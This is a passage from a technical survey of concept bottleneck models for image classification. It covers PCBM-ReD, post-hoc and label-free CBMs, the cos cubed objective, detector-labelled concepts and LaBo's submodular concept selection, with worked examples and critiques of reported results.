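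PCBM-ReD, the January 2026 method from *Concepts from Representations*, builds a classifier by decomposing embeddings into concepts. Language models name and rate candidate concepts, and the method keeps those rated above 6 out of 10. It then selects concepts one at a time without using class labels, each time adding the one whose text vector most reduces the error in reconstructing a sample of training embeddings from all the concepts chosen so far. It drops any candidate whose vector is an exact linear combination of those already chosen.

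The next step decomposes each image with orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the concept that best matches the part of the embedding not yet explained, refits the coefficients of all the concepts picked so far, and repeats until it reaches a set number of concepts. The result is

f(x) = Σ_j w_j(x) c_j + ε(x)

where ε(x) is the part that the concepts fail to explain. PCBM-ReD discards ε(x) and trains a linear layer on the sum. If v_y is the layer's weight vector for class y, the class score is

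Σ_j w_j(x) ⟨v_y, c_j⟩ + b_y

This has the form of a concept bottleneck, where the coefficient w_j(x) is the concept score and ⟨v_y, c_j⟩ is the weight of concept j for class y. Before training, v_y is the text embedding of "This is a photo of" followed by the class name, so the initial weight of "striped fur" for the tiger class is CLIP's similarity between "striped fur" and the tiger prompt.

Post-hoc CBM limits how many concepts each class uses, whereas PCBM-ReD limits how many each image uses. *Concepts from Representations* describes the result as a few key concepts per image, but the published settings search for the best number of non-zero coefficients from 650 upwards. The default backbone's shared image–text space has 768 dimensions, so there can be at most 768 independent concepts. With at least 650 terms in an explanation, the top three concepts that a reader sees may account for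 little of the class score. An embedding rebuilt from so many independent vectors also loses little of the original, so it is unsurprising that a classifier does well on it. The method can work with fewer concepts, as accuracy averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset nearly levelled off at 300.

On the same three datasets, accuracy was clearly lower when CLIP similarities replaced the decomposition's coefficients as concept scores. Similarities to a set of independent concepts contain the same information as the coefficients, so the drop probably comes more from the difficulty of training on strongly correlated scores than from missing information.

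Decomposition can be unstable when concepts are near-synonyms. If the vectors for "dog" and "canine" are almost parallel, either can stand in for the other, and a small change in the image may switch the explanation between them. Bhalla and colleagues reduce this risk by removing concepts with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another concept. PCBM-ReD checks for exact linear dependence, which doesn't rule out near-synonyms.

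### Labelled concepts against text concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone for both kinds of concept vector, so one linear probe serves as the baseline for both. Besides the two CIFAR datasets, they tested on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, again with the 170 BRODEN concepts as the labelled bank. The task is to detect 20 kinds of object that tend to appear with something else, such as wine glasses with dining tables. For this task they report mean average precision, which is higher when images with the object rank above those without it.

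| Dataset | Linear probe | Labelled concepts | Text concepts | Size of text bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 206 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 527 |
| COCO-Stuff | 77.0% | 74.1% | 75.5% | 822 |

On each dataset, the text concepts close about half the gap to the linear probe. The differences are much larger than the variation between training runs. Encoding the 170 BRODEN names with CLIP's text encoder would have separated the effect of the new vectors from the effect of the new concept list.

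Midavaine and colleagues reproduced the finding that post-hoc CBMs can do without labelled concept images. They also tried the method on sound, using AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP to audio. Text concepts take less work to obtain than labelled ones, but apparently aren't reliably more accurate. On UrbanSound8K, a set of city noises, text concepts reached 55.8% accuracy and labelled concepts 41.1%, against 61.3% for the original model. On ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, text concepts reached 28.0% and labelled concepts 40.0%, both far below the original model's 67.0%.

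### Eight concepts for skin lesions

With eight dermatology concepts from a separate dataset, Derm7pt, the bottleneck came close to the original network at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in HAM10000, a collection of photographs. The original network, which served as the backbone, was an Inception model already trained on HAM10000. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.947 for the bottleneck and 0.963 for the network. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one.

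The weights are also consistent with dermatologists' findings. Blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks count towards malignancy, while typical networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules count against it.

Eight concepts may be enough here because the task has only two classes. A linear classifier needs only one direction in the embedding space to separate two classes, and this backbone had already learned to separate them. Eight vectors that each overlap somewhat with that direction may recover most of it. Eight concepts would be much more restrictive with 200 bird species.

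A second test used the same backbone and concepts on another photograph collection, SIIM-ISIC, with 2,000 images for training and 500 for testing. The bottleneck's AUROC was 0.736, against 0.821 for a linear probe. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the bottleneck as matching the original model on both datasets, which is reasonable for HAM10000 but not for SIIM-ISIC, where the gap is 0.085. The eight concepts evidently miss information in the embedding that helps with the SIIM-ISIC images.

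### How much annotation the vectors save

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the post-hoc version with the original design on the bird dataset. Both models learned the same 112 attributes from the task's own training images, and both used a linear final layer and the same frozen ResNet-18. The post-hoc version reached 58.8% accuracy. With all the annotations, the original design reached 62.9%, slightly more than the ordinary network's 61.2%, but it needed about 20 times as many annotations as the post-hoc version just to match that version's accuracy.

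Fifty pairs of images for each of 112 concepts come to 11,200 annotations. Twenty times as many would be about 224,000, or 2,000 photographs labelled for every concept. That is a large reduction in labelling for a loss of about four points. But Koh and colleagues trained the entire network on the concepts, whereas here the backbone was frozen for both models. The factor of 20 therefore applies to learning concepts on top of fixed features and may not hold for the original design at its best.

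### Removing a concept from the model

If a concept vector represents the concept it is named after, setting its weight to zero should stop the model from using that concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on classes that appeared with a particular object in training but not in testing. In one case, every training photograph of a table contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, then scaled up the remaining weights to keep the total the same. Across ten such cases, average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0%, compared with 85.9% after retraining on images like the test images. Deletion alone raised it to 68.6%, so most of the gain came from rescaling. Larger weights for "table" can make the model choose that class more often, even if it still relies on dogs.

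Midavaine and colleagues couldn't reproduce the improvement. Their model's accuracy stayed at 86.4% after the edit. In a second experiment, volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3%, whereas in the original study it rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. The evidence for this kind of editing is weak, although the two teams probably didn't run quite the same test. Their starting accuracies differ a lot, and Midavaine and colleagues note that details and code were missing.

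Deleting the score for "dog" might do little if its concept vector overlaps with those for "canine" and "fur", because their scores still contain much of the same information. This may be less of a problem for decomposition. When Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from their decompositions of celebrity portraits, a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 59%, while its accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 89% to 85%.

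### Where the vectors stop working

The Inception network for skin lesions has no matching text encoder, so its concepts had to come from labelled images. Switching to CLIP wouldn't necessarily help, because CLIP represents everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" much better than specialist ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite blue-whitish veils, one of their eight skin concepts, as an example of a concept CLIP represents poorly.

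Vectors learned from labelled images work with any backbone, but they inherit the biases of the example images. If most of the striped examples are zebras, the SVM may learn a direction that represents zebras as much as stripes. The vectors may also fail to transfer to the task's images. In a test with synthetic shapes, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that vectors learned from visually different images identified concepts with 98% accuracy on those images but 77% on the task's images, while class accuracy stayed at 100%.

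For backbones other than CLIP, *Concepts from Representations* proposes captioning a set of images and asking a language model which captions mention the concept. The answers divide the images into positive and negative examples for computing a concept activation vector as before. This removes the need for human labelling, but the vector then depends on what the captions mention.

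## Label-free bottlenecks: learning a projection that imitates CLIP's concept scores

Label-free CBM, designed by Oikarinen and colleagues, uses CLIP to score the task's own training images on every concept, then trains a linear layer on top of another backbone to reproduce the pattern of those scores. It therefore needs no images labelled with concepts. The finished model doesn't need CLIP, so its backbone can be an ordinary image classifier such as a ResNet.

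### Matching a column of scores

Suppose there are n training images x_1, …, x_n and k concepts with names t_1, …, t_k. CLIP first fills an n × k matrix P, whose entry

P_ij = E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j)

is the similarity between image i and concept j. ImageNet has over a million training images, so with the 4,505 concepts of the published ImageNet model, P has more than 4.5 billion entries.

The backbone turns the same images into embeddings, and the concept layer W_c, which starts with random weights, turns each embedding into k concept scores. The scores of the jth output, or concept neuron, on all n images form its activation pattern q_j. Training at this stage uses no class labels and adjusts row j of W_c until q_j resembles column j of P.

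Each concept neuron learns separately, because the objective is a sum with one term per concept, and each term depends only on that concept's row of W_c. If CLIP gives "muzzle" and "tail" almost the same scores, the two neurons will learn almost the same thing, since no term penalizes similarity between neurons.

Training on the task's own images avoids the problem of vectors that don't transfer from one image collection to another. It also lets the model keep a specialised backbone. For the birds, Oikarinen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise the 200 species. Building a model takes a few minutes to 20 hours on one graphics processor. Most of that time is spent computing the embeddings and CLIP's scores, which later models for the same dataset can reuse.

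### The cos cubed objective

The idea of comparing activation patterns comes from *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method by Oikarinen and Weng for naming the neurons of an existing network. It records a neuron's activation on a set of images and compares this pattern with CLIP's scores for a long list of concepts on the same images. The best-matching concept becomes the neuron's name. Label-free CBM instead fixes the concept and changes the neuron until the patterns match.

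CLIP-Dissect's best measure of a match, SoftWPMI, is unsuitable for this training. It uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most and gives each a probability of showing the neuron's concept, falling with rank from 0.998 to 0.97. A small change to the neuron's weights usually doesn't change the ranking, so the measure provides no useful gradient for the optimiser.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore designed a smooth measure called cos cubed. It standardises both patterns to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes each entry, and takes the cosine of the angle between the results:

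sim(q_j, p_j) = (q̄_j³ · p̄_j³) / (‖q̄_j³‖ ‖p̄_j³‖)

Here p_j is column j of P, the bar marks a standardised pattern, and the cube applies to each entry separately. The result lies between −1 and 1. Training minimises

L(W_c) = − Σ_j sim(q_j, p_j)

An invented example with five photographs and the concept "striped fur" shows the effect of the cube. The first three columns of numbers are standardised scores from CLIP and two candidate neurons.

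| Photograph | CLIP | Neuron A | Neuron B | CLIP, cubed | A, cubed | B, cubed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.375 | 3.375 | 0.125 |
| Tabby cat | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 3.375 |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Ship | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.375 | −3.375 | −3.375 |

Neuron A swaps the scores of the tabby cat and the horse, while neuron B swaps those of the tiger and the tabby cat. Without cubing the scores, both neurons have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with CLIP. With cubing, neuron A's similarity is 22.75 / 22.81 = 0.997 and neuron B's is 12.25 / 22.81 = 0.537. Cubing makes errors on images with middling scores barely lower the similarity, while errors on images with extreme scores lower it a lot.

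Oikarinen and colleagues say they cube the scores to make the measure more sensitive to highly activating images. But cubing preserves sign, so an image far below the mean counts as much as one equally far above it. The measure favours high scores only if CLIP's scores for a concept have a longer tail above the mean than below it, as seems likely for a rare concept.

The cosine also does not depend on a pattern's overall scale, and standardising the pattern removes its mean, so training does not fix a concept neuron's scale or zero point. Standardising the concept scores before fitting the final layer makes them comparable.

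### Testing the measure on neurons with known roles

To test cos cubed, its designers used it to name neurons whose roles they already knew. Each neuron in the final layer of an ImageNet classifier stands for one class, so a good measure should pick that class's name out of the 1,000. The table gives the percentage of neurons named correctly with each of four sets of images.

| Images | Plain cosine | Cos cubed | SoftWPMI |
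| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.50% | 31.00% | 46.20% |
| BRODEN | 5.70% | 49.40% | 70.50% |
| ImageNet validation set | 15.90% | 87.40% | 95.00% |
| ImageNet validation set and BRODEN | 11.40% | 85.50% | 95.40% |
| Average | 10.38% | 63.33% | 76.78% |

When the possible names were 20,000 common English words, the chosen words had an average similarity of 0.45 to the true class name with either cos cubed or SoftWPMI, compared with 0.26 with the plain cosine.

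Cos cubed is clearly better than the plain cosine at recognising a neuron's concept. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from cubing, because Oikarinen and colleagues don't say whether they standardised the patterns for the plain cosine too. The test is also weak evidence of how well cos cubed works in training, because a neuron optimised for high similarity may exploit weaknesses in the measure that don't matter for ordinary neurons.

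### Early stopping and the 0.45 cutoff

Training stops when the similarity on held-out images begins to fall, because further training would fit the layer to peculiarities of the training images, including chance errors in CLIP's scores. The projection filter then deletes every concept whose neuron has a similarity below 0.45.

A low similarity can mean that the backbone doesn't encode the concept or that CLIP's scores for it are mostly noise. The cutoff removed "a bed" from the CIFAR-10 list, and noise seems the more likely reason because the dataset has no beds. "A wheel" is harder to explain, since two of the ten classes have wheels.

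Passing the cutoff only shows that a neuron's activations are similar to CLIP's scores for a concept. If CLIP consistently scores the concept wrongly, the neuron can reproduce the error and still get a high similarity. A wrong concept score can change a prediction. For example, the ImageNet model classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, with a standardised score of 2.70 for "a hat". Setting that score to zero by hand corrected the prediction. The example doesn't show whether the error came from CLIP or the new layer.

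Oikarinen and colleagues expect the method to do worse in specialised fields where CLIP is weak, such as medicine. In those fields, they recommend using concept labels if they are available, with either the original CBM or post-hoc CBM.

### How well the neurons fit their names

Crowd workers rated all 4,505 concept neurons of the ImageNet model, with three workers per neuron. They scored from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name matched the ten held-out images that activated the neuron most. They did the same for the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of the ResNet-50 backbone, using the names CLIP-Dissect had given them.

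The concept neurons got an average rating of 3.91 and the ordinary neurons 3.65. Workers agreed or strongly agreed with the name in 76.4% of ratings for the concept neurons, compared with 65.2% for the ordinary ones. Four of the researchers also rated 100 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They gave lower ratings overall, but the concept neurons still averaged higher, at 3.66 compared with 3.30.

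With so many ratings, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is also fairly demanding for concept neurons, because each has to fit a name chosen in advance, while an ordinary neuron gets whichever name fits it best. But the workers saw only ten of the 50,000 validation images for each neuron. Middling concept scores also affect predictions, and cos cubed gives them little weight, so the ratings probably show the neurons at their best.

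In a second study, workers compared explanations for 350 photographs. Each explanation named the five concepts that contributed most to the prediction. They preferred Label-free CBM's explanations to those of a standard ResNet-50 with automatically named neurons about 64% of the time. The comparison included only photographs that all the models had classified correctly, so it doesn't show how useful the explanations are when a model is wrong.

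CLIP-Dissect's similarity score can replace human ratings, which are expensive. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) used it to measure the interpretability of 65,536 neurons in a sparse autoencoder. However, the score can't detect a concept that CLIP itself represents incorrectly. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates methods for naming neurons, raises the related objection that CLIP-Dissect's names depend on CLIP, which is itself hard to interpret.

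### Labels from an object detector

A CLIP score has no natural threshold between "present" and "absent". *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces the scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase and gives each box a confidence. A language model first lists concepts for each class, as in Label-free CBM. The detector then searches each training image for the concepts listed for that image's class. The method discards boxes with a confidence below 0.15 and labels a concept as present if any box for it remains. It drops concepts that never get a box. This should remove invisible ones such as "loud music", which Srivastava and colleagues found in Label-free CBM.

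The concept layer learns to predict these labels with binary cross-entropy. If o_ij is 1 when image i has concept j and 0 otherwise, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability, the loss for one image is

− Σ_j [ o_ij log σ(s_j(x_i)) + (1 − o_ij) log(1 − σ(s_j(x_i))) ]

Most concepts are absent from most images, so training gives extra weight to the positive labels. It also sometimes crops an image to one of its boxes and labels only that box's concept as present, which should make it harder for the model to learn "blue wings" from the bird's surroundings. Cropping a fifth of the time hardly changes class accuracy on the bird images (75.8%, compared with 75.7% without cropping), but cropping every time lowers it to 72.3%.

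Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector's labels against the human labels for the birds. At a confidence threshold of 0.15, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, but only 72% of its positive labels were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.20 lowered the share found to 87% without making the positive labels more reliable. In this range, the detector's confidence evidently does little to distinguish correct boxes from wrong ones.

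The method makes a different kind of error because it queries the detector only for the concepts listed for an image's own class. It marks every other concept as absent, even if it is visible. If "striped fur" were on the list for tigers but not for zebras, every zebra would be labelled as lacking it. A concept on only one class's list can have positive labels only in that class, so its neuron may learn to recognise the class instead of the concept. The high recall makes this more likely, because nearly every image of the class gets the label.

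People still slightly preferred VLG-CBM's explanations to Label-free CBM's. Across 200 images with three raters each, the average rating was 3.33 on a scale where 3 means the two explanations are equally reasonable and 5 strongly favours VLG-CBM. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the detector, because VLG-CBM also used far fewer concepts per class.

Its explanations also rely less on absent concepts, such as "NOT mane". On the bird images, absent concepts made up 0.6% of the five largest contributions per image, compared with 23% for Label-free CBM. This may be because a neuron trained with a detector has a low activation on most images and a high one on a few, so after standardising, the activation for an absent concept is only slightly below average and contributes little.

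### A non-linear concept layer

The concept layers described so far are linear, so each one multiplies out with the final layer into a single linear classifier. CBM-Suite, the 2026 framework by Tapli and colleagues, prevents this with a two-layer network. Between its two linear steps is a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network learns to reproduce an image–text model's standardised scores by minimising the squared error

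(1/n) Σ_i ‖s(x_i) − p̄_i‖²

where p̄_i holds the standardised scores of image i on all concepts.

Unlike cos cubed, this squared-error loss also fixes the scale and zero point of each score, but it doesn't give extra weight to extreme images. If the last linear step includes a constant, it can shift and rescale a neuron's output, and minimising the squared error is then equivalent to maximising the ordinary correlation with the teacher. Neurons A and B in the five-photograph example would be equally good starting points.

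The ReLU reduces accuracy, from 87.96% to 82.27% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A linear layer probably passes more of the embedding to the final layer, including information that the concepts' names don't describe. Tapli and colleagues raised the ReLU model's accuracy to about 85.5% by also training the final layer to imitate the outputs of a linear probe.

They also compared CLIP with three newer image–text models as teachers. With a ResNet backbone on ImageNet100, class accuracy was 90.1% with SigLIP, 89.2% with CLIP, 87.0% with FLAIR and 85.6% with SAIL.

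These figures don't show which teacher gives the best concept scores. Tapli and colleagues also measured how selective the scores are, by turning each image's 100 highest scores into probabilities and computing their entropy, which is lower when a few concepts stand out and is at most about 4.61. On ImageNet100, SAIL averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for terms from Roman law, while CLIP averaged 4.48 for both. SAIL was the only one of the four teachers whose scores clearly distinguished relevant concepts from legal terms, yet it produced the least accurate classifier. Selective scores can still be wrong, but this result is a reason not to choose a teacher by class accuracy alone.

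### Doing without CLIP

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* that imitating CLIP means interpreting the backbone through CLIP's notion of similarity. The bottleneck can also inherit CLIP's weaknesses, such as its tendency to be misled by text in an image. Their alternative needs a backbone that already has a classifier, and it connects images to language through the classifier's class names.

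The method first encodes a prompt for each class, such as "an image of a goldfish", with MiniLM, a text encoder trained only on text. Call the resulting vector u_c for class c. A small non-linear network then learns to map the frozen embedding f(x) to a vector g(x) in the text encoder's space. If o_c(x) is the probability that the original classifier gives to class c, the training minimises

− Σ_c o_c(x) log softmax_c(g(x) · u)

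where softmax_c(g(x) · u) is the probability of class c when g(x) · u_1, g(x) · u_2 and so on serve as the class scores. In other words, an image's similarities to the class prompts should reproduce the classifier's own predictions. This requires images and class names, but no captions, concept labels or class labels beyond those that trained the original classifier. Across 40 classifiers, predicting from the prompts instead of the original final layer cost about 0.2 points of accuracy on average.

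Because g(x) lies in the text encoder's space, it can be compared with any phrase. If v_j is the text vector of concept j, the concept score is g(x) · v_j. The final layer needs no training either, since the weight of concept j for class c is simply the similarity of their text vectors:

class score = Σ_j (g(x) · v_j)(v_j · u_c)

This approach is weak because the training connects images only to class names. A photograph of a goldfish gets a high score for "fins" because the text encoder places "fins" near "goldfish", so it would probably score high even if the fins were hidden. The network can learn some differences between images of the same class, because the classifier's probabilities vary from image to image, but it never receives direct evidence of what fins look like.

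Sammani and colleagues tested whether the predictions depend on the concepts. They built a model with five relevant concepts for each of ten ImageNet classes, then set the correct class's concept scores to zero. With a ResNet-50 backbone, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 76.0%. So the model uses those scores, but the test doesn't show that they reflect what is visible in the image.

The text encoder also confuses word senses. With the 20,000 most common English words as concepts, the class "drake", a male duck, gets concepts such as "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician than with the bird. The African grey, a parrot, gets "tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues consider this minor because the wrong associations supply only about 0.01% of the class score. But if all 20,000 concepts contributed equally, each would supply 0.005%, so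 the 0.01% figure doesn't show that these concepts matter less than the others. They also report that the problem is much less severe with Label-free CBM's concept list.

### Which errors the bottleneck inherits

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared the concepts in LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM with expert labels on three datasets. They gave all three models the experts' own list of concepts, so a poor list couldn't explain any disagreement. They judged each concept by its AUROC, because a model that never detects a rare concept can still have high accuracy on it. The teachers' labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', and the models often predicted the right class from low-quality concepts.

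Whether a teacher's errors matter depends on their pattern as well as their number. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for losses such as squared error and binary cross-entropy, a linear concept layer can still learn the right concept from wrong labels if

E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) f(x)] = 0

where c̃(x) is the teacher's label, c*(x) is the true one, and E is the average over images. The condition says that the errors must be unrelated to every coordinate of the embedding. Random mistakes satisfy it approximately and cancel out over many images. If the teacher reports a boat whenever it detects water, the errors follow a feature that the backbone encodes, and the concept layer learns them.

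They tested this on synthetic images of single objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They trained a final layer as usual, and also applied a fixed rule that gives the correct class, out of 36, whenever the concepts are correct. The teacher models included DINOv3, another vision model that can compare images with text.

| Source of the concept labels | Training method | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
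| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels with 25% random errors | Label-free CBM | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | Label-free CBM | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | Label-free CBM | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The mathematical result doesn't cover cos cubed, but judging by the first row, cos cubed seems to tolerate random errors too. CLIP's errors were much more harmful, and the trained final layer hid them almost completely. Grounding DINO's 85% is misleading, because each object has only a few of the concepts, so a model that marks most concepts absent is usually right. The detector often missed concepts in these images but found too many in the bird photographs.

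Simple shapes on a white background are very different from the photographs these teachers learned from, so the results probably exaggerate how badly they do on ordinary images. Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking teachers by the average correlation between their errors and the embedding, where lower is better. Grounding DINO scored 0.142, CLIP 0.152 and DINOv3 0.155. These differences are small, and Grounding DINO produced the least usable concepts under the fixed rule, so the correlation isn't enough to choose a teacher. Computing it also requires true concept labels for at least some images, which label-free methods are meant to do without.

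## Language in a Bottle: choosing discriminative and varied concepts for each class

LaBo, which Yang and colleagues built around GPT-3's descriptions, has no learned concept layer. It uses CLIP's similarity between an image and a phrase directly as the concept score, so it can't correct the scores of phrases that CLIP handles badly. GPT-3's 500 sentences per class yield far more phrases than a bottleneck needs, and many are nearly identical. LaBo keeps 50 phrases per class by default, or 10,000 concepts for the 200 bird species.

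### What LaBo looks for in a set of phrases

Let S_y be the candidate phrases for class y. LaBo looks for a subset C_y of k phrases with a high value of

F(C_y) = α Σ_{c ∈ C_y} D(c) + β Σ_{a ∈ S_y} max_{c ∈ C_y} φ(a, c)

The sum of D(c) rewards phrases that discriminate between classes, the other sum rewards coverage of the candidates, and α and β set the balance between the two.

To compute D(c), LaBo averages the phrase's CLIP score over the training images of each class, then divides each average by the total for all N classes. This gives every class y′ a share p(y′|c), and the shares add up to 1. D(c) is their negative entropy:

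D(c) = Σ_{y′} p(y′|c) log p(y′|c)

This term is 0 if one class has the whole share and −log N if all N classes have equal shares, as they nearly would for "has feathers" on the bird dataset. Yang and colleagues want it to favour phrases that match class y and few others. But the formula treats all classes alike, so a phrase that GPT-3 wrongly listed for tigers can score highly by matching only lions.

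The coverage term finds the phrase in the chosen set most similar to each candidate a, and adds up these similarities. The similarity φ is the cosine similarity between two phrases' CLIP text vectors. According to the *Facility Location* documentation page for apricot, the software LaBo uses, maximising such a function picks examples that represent the data well. Yang and colleagues describe the term as minimising the largest distance between a candidate and the chosen set, but the formula is a sum, so one poorly covered phrase lowers the total only slightly. If GPT-3 describes a tiger's stripes in 40 ways and its ears in one, covering the stripes counts about 40 times as much.

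F is submodular, which means that adding a phrase v to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B) whenever A ⊆ B and v is not in B

Coverage has this property because the more phrases a set contains, the less a new one can improve on the best match so far. The discriminability term is a sum, so each phrase adds the same amount whatever else is in the set.

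### A greedy choice among three candidates

There are about 10^69 ways to choose 50 phrases out of 500, too many to try. LaBo uses a greedy algorithm, which adds one phrase at a time and always takes the one that raises F most.

In this invented example, the target class is tiger, the other classes are lion and horse, and α = β = 1. The shares for tiger, lion and horse are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for "orange fur with black stripes", 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "striped orange coat", and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for "long white whiskers". The two stripe phrases have a similarity of 0.9, and the whiskers phrase has a similarity of 0.5 to each.

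| Candidate | D | Coverage on its own | F on its own | Added coverage in round 2 | Change in F in round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange fur with black stripes | −0.950 | 2.4 | 1.450 | chosen | chosen |
| Striped orange coat | −1.030 | 2.4 | 1.370 | 0.1 | −0.930 |
| Long white whiskers | −1.055 | 2.0 | 0.945 | 0.5 | −0.555 |

The algorithm first selects "orange fur with black stripes". "Striped orange coat" scored almost as high, but it now adds almost no coverage, so the algorithm selects "long white whiskers" next. If it had used discriminability alone, it would have selected "striped orange coat" instead.

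Real discriminability values are much closer together because CLIP's scores are. Suppose a phrase averages 0.30 on one bird species and 0.25 on the other 199. Its D(c) is about −5.29822, while a phrase that matches every species equally gets −5.29832. That difference of 0.0001 would be negligible next to coverage, which is a sum over hundreds of candidates. This is presumably why Yang and colleagues' tuned settings pair a weight of 10 million, or 100 million for ImageNet, with one between 0 and 15. The large weight must be α. For CIFAR-100 with all the training data, the other weight is 0, so LaBo takes the 50 most discriminative phrases. Taking the top items by a single score finds the exact maximum but does not penalise redundancy, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) points out.

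### What the greedy algorithm guarantees

Yang and colleagues describe F as monotone, meaning that adding a phrase never lowers its value. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that when a submodular function is monotone and zero on the empty set, the greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. *Mind the Tail* (2026) applies this theorem to selecting training images. Its function does meet the conditions, because it is a sum of logarithms of one plus a non-negative amount.

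As written, LaBo's function doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. D(c) is never positive, and in the example, adding either possible second phrase lowered F. With an α of 10 million, F is negative for any set of 50 phrases. Since 63% of a negative number is higher than the number itself, the theorem would require the greedy set to score higher than the best one.

Adding log N to every D(c) solves the problem. The new value is never negative, and it measures how far a phrase's shares are from equal. The coverage term is monotone as long as the similarities aren't negative, which apricot requires anyway. Every set of k phrases gains the same amount, αk log N, so the ranking of sets stays the same and the greedy algorithm makes the same choices. But the 63% now applies to the shifted function. For the original function, with G the greedy set and O the best one, the theorem gives only

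F(G) ≥ (1 − 1/e) F(O) − αk log N / e

In the example, the theorem guarantees a value of at least −0.24, but even the worst pair of phrases scores 0.52. The greedy algorithm found the best pair, which scores 0.895, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also bounds F, not accuracy, so only experiments can show whether the selection is useful.

### From concept scores to classes

LaBo computes the score of class y as

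z_y = Σ_c ω_{y,c} s_c

where s_c is the raw CLIP dot product for concept c, without standardisation, and the weights ω come from applying a softmax to a learned matrix W. Yang and colleagues write that the softmax runs along the concepts, which would make each class's weights add up to 1. Their printed formula sums over the classes instead, which would make each concept's weights add up to 1.

The two versions can give different predictions. For example, suppose the entries of W for "black stripes" and "mane" are 2 and 1 for tiger and 0 and 1 for lion, and an image scores 0.20 for "black stripes" and 0.25 for "mane".

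| Softmax over | Tiger's weights | Lion's weights | Tiger's score | Lion's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.213 | 0.237 |
| Classes | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.50 | 0.301 | 0.149 |

When the softmax runs over classes, tiger's weights add up to more than lion's. CLIP's scores are nearly all positive, so tiger gets an advantage on almost any image. Normalising over concepts avoids this, which suggests that the mistake is in the formula, not the wording.

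Before training, LaBo sets W_{y,c} higher if concept c was chosen from GPT-3's descriptions of class y. If no two classes share a concept, the untrained model predicts the class whose own 50 concepts have the highest average score. This holds for both versions of the softmax, because every class starts with the same pattern of weights. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* tested this kind of prediction with LaBo's concept lists and found accuracies of 37.8% on ImageNet and 16.2% on the birds. With all the training data, LaBo reaches about 84% and 82%, so GPT-3's associations are a rough starting point that training has to improve a lot.

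Even so, training may not move individual weights far from their initial values. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* prints values for the three highest-weighted LaBo concepts of eight classes, and all 24 lie between 1.01 and 1.18. The caption describes them as concept activations, but a cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so they are more likely to be entries of W. If those entries started at 1, which seems likely given their values, training barely changed them. After the softmax, an entry of 1.18 counts only 1.2 times as much as an entry of 1. A list of a class's top three concepts would then leave out most of what determines its score.

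Yang and colleagues also replaced the softmax with other functions and averaged the accuracy over 11 datasets.

| Function applied to W | 1-shot | Full data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.66% | 81.32% |
| ReLU | 50.40% | 68.01% |
| Sigmoid | 52.15% | 81.42% |
| Softmax | 63.03% | 85.71% |

Unrestricted weights could take any values that the softmax produces, so their lower accuracy must come from how the model trains rather than from what it can express. The sigmoid also keeps the weights positive, so positivity alone doesn't explain the softmax's higher accuracy. The softmax may do better because it also fixes the sum of each class's weights, so one concept's weight can grow only if others shrink.

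### What positive weights rule out

With the softmax over concepts, the two layers of LaBo multiply out to one vector per class,

v_y = Σ_c ω_{y,c} T(c)

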